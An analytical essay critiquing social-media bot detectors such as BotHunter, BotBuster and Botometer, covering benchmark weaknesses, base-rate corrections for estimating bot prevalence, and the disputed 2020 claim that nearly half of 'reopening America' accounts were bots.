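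BotHunter scored higher than BotBuster-4 on every dataset with a human majority and lower on every dataset with a bot majority. If the scores are accuracy, BotHunter's are fairly close to the share of humans in each set, as one would expect of a detector that rarely labels an account a bot. The thresholds probably contributed, since Ng and Carley used 0.7 for BotHunter and 0.5 for BotBuster. On the three sets with a human majority, labeling every account human would have scored higher than BotBuster-4 did. Most real populations have a human majority, so this is a serious weakness for estimating how common bots are.

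### The test on TwiBot-20

The best evidence comes from a held-out test on TwiBot-20, the benchmark of hand-labelled accounts from 2020 described in the first section. BotBuster-4's training data ended in 2019. Ng and Carley report macro-F1 scores of 60.92 for BotBuster-4, 49.02 for BotHunter and 20.86 for Botometer on the 1,183 test accounts.

Ng and Carley describe this as "2-4 times better accuracy" than existing tools. BotBuster-4's score is 2.9 times Botometer's but only 1.24 times BotHunter's, or 1.16 times on the accounts that BotHunter could score. Botometer's result may also be unusually poor. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) measured 56% accuracy for Botometer in *TwiBot-20*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. Ng and Carley queried the live service later, when some accounts had disappeared and others may have changed.

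Their table also has a score of 85.46, which they attribute to Feng and colleagues' own model and its possible use of network data. The same number appears in Feng and colleagues' paper as the score of a random forest from the Botometer team, which uses only profile data. That model had trained on other accounts from TwiBot-20, so it had an easier task than BotBuster. Its score also cannot be a macro-F1, because macro-F1 never exceeds accuracy when there are two classes, and the model's accuracy was 82%.

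### Simple rules that beat complex detectors

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) help to explain such results in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. They trained decision trees with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions on 11 benchmark data sets. On most of the sets, the trees came within five percentage points of the best published model's accuracy. For one widely used set, asking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough for 98% accuracy. The humans in that set came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the question separated accounts by where they were collected, not by whether they were automated.

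Five of these data sets overlap with BotBuster's mixed sets, though the copies differ somewhat in size. The trees were more accurate than BotBuster-4 on all five, whether BotBuster-4 was trained on each set alone or on the merged data. On midterm-2018, where BotBuster outperformed BotHunter by the widest margin, a tree with a single question was 97% accurate.

On TwiBot-20, asking only whether an account is verified gave 82%. Feng and colleagues had automatically labelled every verified account human, so the question partly recovers their labelling method. BotBuster's known-information rule uses the same sign, which makes it possible to estimate how well the experts did without it:

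- Hays and colleagues' figures imply that almost no bots in the test set were verified, and that about 60% of the humans were, or some 326 accounts.
- This is about 28% of the test set, the same share that Ng and Carley say had known information.
- If the rule scored these accounts correctly, a macro-F1 of 60.92 means that the experts were right about only 46% to 50% of the rest.

Random guessing would have done about as well. Calling every unverified account a bot would have given a macro-F1 of about 80. If the rule worked as described and the published figures are sound, the estimate suggests that the experts contributed very little on these new accounts.

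Hays and colleagues also tested how well detectors transfer by training a random forest on all the data sets but one and testing it on the one left out. On six of the ten sets in this test, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bots and humans classified correctly) was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. The better results mostly came from sets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The forest used only four features, such as the numbers of followers and tweets. BotBuster also uses text, so it could in principle transfer better, but the TwiBot-20 result is little evidence of this.

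Merging benchmarks, as Ng and Carley did, does not solve the problem. Hays and colleagues could tell with 97% accuracy which of seven data sets a spam bot came from. A model trained on merged data can therefore learn to recognise each source and assign its most common label, especially when a source has only one label. This raises the model's score when it is tested on the same sources, as in BotHunter's cross-validation. *BotMoE* (2023), a paper on a later detector, makes the related objection that BotBuster assumes bots are alike across Twitter communities.

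Ng and Carley concede that some labels may be wrong and that detectors need continual updating. They suggest that BotBuster did worst on data sets from 2017 because bots have changed over time. Another possible explanation is that they downloaded the profiles and posts in July 2021, four years after the accounts were labeled, and some accounts may have changed owners or behavior by then.

### The 2024 version

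BotBuster For Everyone, which Ng and Carley published in 2024, covers Twitter, Reddit and Instagram. It replaces the neural networks with small decision trees and similar models that run on an ordinary computer. Scoring 759 accounts took 3.9 minutes, and at that rate a million would take about three and a half days. The features are simpler, such as the number of digits in a name or the words in a description. Instead of using a gating network, the program takes a plain average of whichever models have data. It also drops the fixed known-information rule, although verification remains a feature and "bot" is the most informative word in descriptions.

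Each model returns a probability for "bot" and one for "human". The program averages each across the models and chooses the label with the higher average. The two averages add up to 1, so the program labels an account a bot exactly when its average bot probability is above 0.5. This is the same threshold that the first BotBuster used, although Ng and Carley say that comparing the two probabilities removes the need for one. Users can apply a different threshold themselves.

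BotBuster's average accuracy over nine data sets was about 75%, compared with 35% for BotHunter and 31% for Botometer. This comparison is of little use. Ng and Carley tested BotBuster on whole data sets after training it on 80% of most of them, and they acknowledge that some of the test accounts were in its training data. They also treated every account that a tool could not process as "human". BotHunter and Botometer cannot read Reddit or Instagram data, so they scored about zero on both, which lowered their averages.

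The individual results are mixed. On midterm-2018 the new model's accuracy was 85%, but calling every account a bot would have given 84%. It found 60% of the Instagram bots, which were all fake followers that the researchers had bought. On Reddit its accuracy was about 36%, while calling every account a bot would have given about 75%. Ng and Carley then applied the model to a week of posts after the 2020 American election and found more bots on Reddit (35%) than on Twitter (29%). Because the model was so inaccurate on Reddit, its errors could easily explain that difference.

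In a further test on TwiBot-20, the 2024 version was 57% accurate, when calling every account a bot would have been 54% accurate. Its macro-F1 was 50.69, about ten points below BotBuster-4's. It is faster and covers more platforms, but there is no evidence that it is more accurate on unfamiliar accounts.

Researchers outside Carley's group have since tested BotBuster's design on a newer kind of bot, which had learned by trial and error to gain influence while evading a different detector. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a simulated social network where 80 of these bots tried to sway human participants over five days. The researchers trained BotBuster separately on three older benchmarks. The version trained on TwiBot-20 reached an accuracy of 56% and an F1 of 0.58 for bots, and the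 other two did worse. Another detector in the study labelled every account a bot and had an accuracy of 51%. The participants' own reports, weighted by how reliable each person was, reached an accuracy of 65%.

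## From scores to a claim about how many accounts are bots

The same error rates produce very different numbers of wrong verdicts depending on how many bots there are to find. At a threshold of 0.5, Beskow and Carley's best Tier 1 model caught 184 of 337 bots in the held-out test (a recall of 54.6%) and flagged 40 of 336 humans (a false positive rate of 11.9%). Applied to 10,000 accounts, those rates give:

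| True share of bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 273 | 1,131 | 1,404 | 19% |
| 15% | 819 | 1,012 | 1,831 | 45% |
| 50% | 2,730 | 595 | 3,325 | 82% |

A researcher who reported the share of accounts flagged as the share of bots would report 14% when the true share was 5%, and 33% when it was 50%. The raw count is too high when bots are rare and too low when they are common. With these rates, the errors cancel when about 21% of the accounts are bots, because the number of humans wrongly flagged then equals the number of bots missed. The total would be right, but 45% of the flagged accounts would belong to humans.

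### Correcting the count

The flagged accounts are a mixture of bots caught and humans wrongly flagged:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the first row of the table, this is (0.1404 − 0.1190) / (0.5460 − 0.1190), or about 5%. The correction fixes only the total and does not identify which of the 1,404 accounts are the 273 bots.

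It also needs both error rates to hold for the new population, and small errors in them can change the estimate a lot. A test on 336 humans only narrows the false positive rate to between about 9% and 16%. If the model flagged 14% of a new set of accounts, a false positive rate of 9% would put the true share of bots at 11%, and a rate of 16% would put it below zero. A different language, topic or year can change the error rates much more than this sampling error does.

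If the rates above are right, the flagged share must lie between 11.9% (no accounts are bots) and 54.6% (all accounts are bots). A share outside that range means that at least one rate is wrong. Wrong rates can also produce a plausible answer, so a share within the range doesn't confirm the rates.

### Botometer and the German politicians

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, measured this effect in Botometer. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The humans included members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and many of the bots described themselves as bots, so most accounts should have been easy to classify. The remaining accounts came from a labelled set made by Botometer's developers.

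They then resampled the accounts to give a population with 15% bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German parties' followers had used. Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. These figures imply that it flagged only about 2.5% of the humans. Humans still made up a large share of the flagged accounts because there were nearly six humans for every bot and Botometer caught few of the bots.

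The results were worse for German politicians combined with the mostly English-language bots. At the same threshold, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. This comparison also shows why a good published test score can be misleading. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cut the share of bots from 64% to 15%, ROC-AUC, which measures how well the scores separate bots from humans, barely changed. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.81 to 0.30.

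The count also depended on the day. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, as did 7% of the German politicians.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated, which is a reasonable objection in principle because many politicians have staff and scheduling software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore checked all 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged. They found signs of automation on one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter. Even if she is counted as a bot, the other 26 were errors. Most of those 26 had hardly tweeted.

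This study used a version of Botometer that its developers have since replaced, and it did not test BotHunter or BotBuster. The same arithmetic applies to Carley's tools, but only with error rates measured for those tools.

### Three detectors on one election

A larger comparison did include BotHunter. Schuchard and Crooks (2021), in *Insights into elections*, ran it alongside Botometer and DeBot on 3.2 million accounts that had tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections. They used a threshold of 0.80 for BotHunter and Botometer, and looked the accounts up in DeBot's archive. BotHunter flagged 130,553 accounts, Botometer 121,780 and DeBot 20,605. Of the 254,492 different accounts flagged, only 18,438 (7.2%) were flagged by more than one tool, and eight by all three.

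The table compares each pair's overlap with the overlap expected if the tools' choices were unrelated. The last column is the Jaccard index, the number of accounts both tools flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged.

| Pair | Flagged by both | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotHunter and Botometer | 16,573 | about 4,970 | 7.0% |
| BotHunter and DeBot | 1,485 | about 840 | 1.0% |
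| Botometer and DeBot | 396 | about 780 | 0.3% |

(The paper prints slightly higher indices, 7.6% and 1.1%, for the first two pairs, because its totals for each pair leave out accounts that several tools flagged. Its pair counts also omit the eight accounts common to all three, which the table restores.)

Schuchard and Crooks conclude that the tools find different kinds of bot, and recommend using several together. Their conclusion has some merit, because DeBot looks for synchronised accounts, each of which may look ordinary by itself. A high threshold also makes every tool miss many bots, so even accurate tools would flag few of the same accounts. If two detectors never flagged a human and each independently caught a tenth of the bots, their Jaccard index would be only about 5%.

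But many false positives would produce the same pattern. A false positive rate of 2% would give BotHunter about 60,000 wrongly flagged humans in this collection, nearly half its list. Botometer's result against DeBot is particularly puzzling because it flagged a smaller share of DeBot's bots (1.9%) than of all accounts (3.8%). Botometer may have missed synchronised bots, or Twitter may have already suspended many of them, which would have stopped Botometer from scoring them. Schuchard and Crooks report no hand check that would separate these explanations. Both readings of the overlap figures are probably partly true, but the figures alone cannot show how much each contributes.

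When tools are combined, as recommended, counting every account that at least one of them flags will find more bots, but it will also include every tool's false positives. The combined figure of 7.95% of accounts is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth than BotHunter's 4.08%.

### The "reopening America" figure

In May 2020 Carnegie Mellon announced that nearly half the Twitter accounts discussing "reopening America" might be bots. Carley's team had collected more than 200 million tweets about the pandemic since January. The claim soon changed as news outlets repeated it:

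- Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion* applied it to users discussing reopening.
- An NPR story, carried as Michigan Public's *Researchers* (2020), applied it to all accounts tweeting about the coronavirus, and then gave 45% as a share of tweets.
- Bloomberg's *We Can’t Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* described the statistic in circulation as more than half of all coronavirus content on Twitter.

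The share of accounts flagged as bots can differ from the share of tweets those accounts sent. In the midterm data, the accounts that Botometer flagged were 3.8% of the total but had sent 9.7% of the tweets.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots* says the researchers used "multiple methods", including checks of followers, tweeting frequency and networks of mentions, but gives no threshold or error rate. It reports that 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters were bots. It also attributes 66% of the tweets about reopening to accounts that were possibly humans with bot assistants, and 34% to definite bots. These shares add up to 100%, which would leave no tweets from people without software. Presumably they cover only the suspicious accounts, but the page does not explain this.

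*Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020), a blog post, cites a more exact statement from a seminar Carley gave on 31 March. She said that about 45% of users in the coronavirus discussion were "more than 50% likely to be bots". This suggests a threshold of 0.5, lower than the 0.6 to 0.8 that she and Beskow recommended for actual use. The wording is also too strong, because in the worked example with 15% bots, an account flagged at that threshold has only a 45% chance of being one.

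With the error rates from that example, a flagged share of 45% implies a true share of 78%, which is higher than anyone proposed. If the true share was 15%, BotHunter must have flagged at least 35% of the humans, even if it caught every bot. Either bots made up most of the discussion, or BotHunter made far more errors than in its held-out test.

The group's later journal article on the reopening protests, *Operation gridlock* (Babcock and Carley, 2021), points to the second explanation. Babcock and Carley ran BotHunter on accounts from April and May 2020 and sorted most of them into supporters and opponents of the protests.

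| BotHunter score | Pro-protest (131,470 accounts) | Anti-protest (264,306 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 62.7% | 53.5% |
| Above 0.75 | 26.3% | 22.9% |

Across both groups, about 57% of accounts would count as bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. "Nearly half" lies between the two, so the headline could easily have depended on the choice of threshold. The pro-protest figure of 62.7% is above the worked example's maximum of 54.6%, and correcting it gives an impossible 119%, so the old error rates clearly did not hold for this population.

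One possible reason is that BotHunter scores accounts higher for being new. Among pro-protest accounts opened since the start of March, 83% scored above 0.5, though only 13% scored above 0.75. Some of these may well have been bots, but new accounts were under 4% of the two groups, so they explain little of the total.

Babcock and Carley are more careful than the headlines were, describing high-scoring accounts as "bot-like" and noting that these are not necessarily automated. But they still treat the larger share of high scores on the pro-protest side as one sign that that side was less organic. The gap of 3.4 percentage points at the 0.75 threshold could come from real bots, or from BotHunter flagging more humans on one side than the other.

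Twitter disputed the May claim at once. The New York Times' *Who's a Bot?* (2020) quotes Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, saying he had "seen no evidence" for it. A company spokesman also told NPR that people use "bot" for many things, including humans who prefer to be anonymous. Twitter had a reason to want a low number, but it also had account data that outsiders lacked. Darius Kazemi, an independent researcher and bot maker, looked for a paper, data or code behind the claim and found none. He also pointed to an informal audit of a few accounts that the group had flagged in April. Some of those accounts belonged to people who posted videos of themselves talking.

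Carley replied that she had held back the data until publication because of Twitter's terms of service and because another team had once taken her group's data and published first. She said she had shared early findings because journalists and colleagues asked for them and she considered it a public service. She also told The New York Times that bots "in and of themselves are not nefarious". That fits her group's definition of a bot, though in May she had told NPR that the activity looked like "a propaganda machine".

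Carley had put the normal level of bot involvement in elections and disasters at 10 to 20%, according to a report quoted in *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19*. Ng and Carley's 2025 paper on what a social media bot is gives about 20% for discussions of global events, less than half the 2020 figure. If the worked example's error rates applied, 20% would be close to the level at which the number of humans wrongly flagged equals the number of bots missed. The total could then be about right even though nearly half the flagged accounts were human.

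### The dispute over hand checks

Some critics think almost all the flagged accounts are human. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots because of their Botometer scores. They found no social bots among them and concluded that such studies had investigated only false positives.

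Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped build Botometer. The paper's main objection is that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling criteria within the study and did not publish a rubric. According to the reply, Gallwitz and Kreil labelled accounts as human even if they posted news headlines automatically or cross-posted through an app, and either ignored suspended accounts or counted them as human. A detector that treats any automated account as a bot would be right to flag the first two kinds.

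This objection is good, and much of the disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil describe social bots as automated accounts that malicious actors use to manipulate opinion. An account that posts headlines automatically is a bot under Carley's definition but not under theirs, so their result does not prove that every flagged account was run by hand. It does cast serious doubt on studies that used Botometer to count manipulators, and the reply offers no alternative count of how many of the flagged accounts were automated.

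Cresci and colleagues also object to condemning a whole field based on one detector, which is fair, since Gallwitz and Kreil's checks don't directly test BotHunter. They similarly object to comparing Hays and colleagues' simple decision trees, each trained on one data set, with a general-purpose tool. But they agree that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

Their own argument implies that a bot count is hard to correct, because the correction depends on the detector's recall. Bots come in groups with shared quirks, and nobody knows how many groups remain undiscovered or what they look like. Researchers therefore cannot draw a random sample of all bots, so they cannot measure recall across all bots.

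Hand-labelling the population itself avoids borrowing error rates from elsewhere. Both Rauchfleisch and Kaiser and Cresci and colleagues advise researchers to check a detector's verdicts by hand, and the former want samples of both the flagged and the unflagged accounts. The estimate is then:

true share = flagged share × bots found in the flagged sample + unflagged share × bots found in the unflagged sample

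People check a sample of flagged accounts and a sample of unflagged ones, then use the share of bots in each to estimate the share among all accounts. Suppose a detector flags 45% of accounts, and checks show that 40% of the flagged sample and 5% of the unflagged sample are bots. The estimate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 21%. The checking takes work. One Italian laboratory needed 12 people for two weeks to validate 1,000 accounts, according to The New York Times. The estimate also depends on whether the checkers can recognise a bot.

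### Accounts run by language models

Language models make that harder. In 2020 Carley advised NPR's audience to look for subtle typos, and said her team looked for messages apparently copied from one bot to the next. A language model can write posts without typos and word each one differently. Using one does not by itself hide an odd posting schedule, a random screen name or a strange set of followers, so BotHunter's higher tiers might lose less accuracy than a detector that relies on text. This is a guess based on how the tools work, because neither BotHunter nor BotBuster has a published error rate for accounts that use language models.

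In a July 2025 revision of their paper, Cresci and colleagues write that the technology available to manipulators, including generative AI, has led some researchers to doubt that bot detection has a long-term future. Others suggest looking for coordinated behaviour, whether by people or software. The paper reports no new test on accounts run by language models.

The closest recent evidence on BotBuster is La Gatta and colleagues' 2026 experiment with evasive bots, in which BotBuster's best version was 56% accurate. About half the accounts were bots, so its recall was only about 12 percentage points higher than its false positive rate. The correction divides by that difference, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimated share of bots by about eight percentage points.
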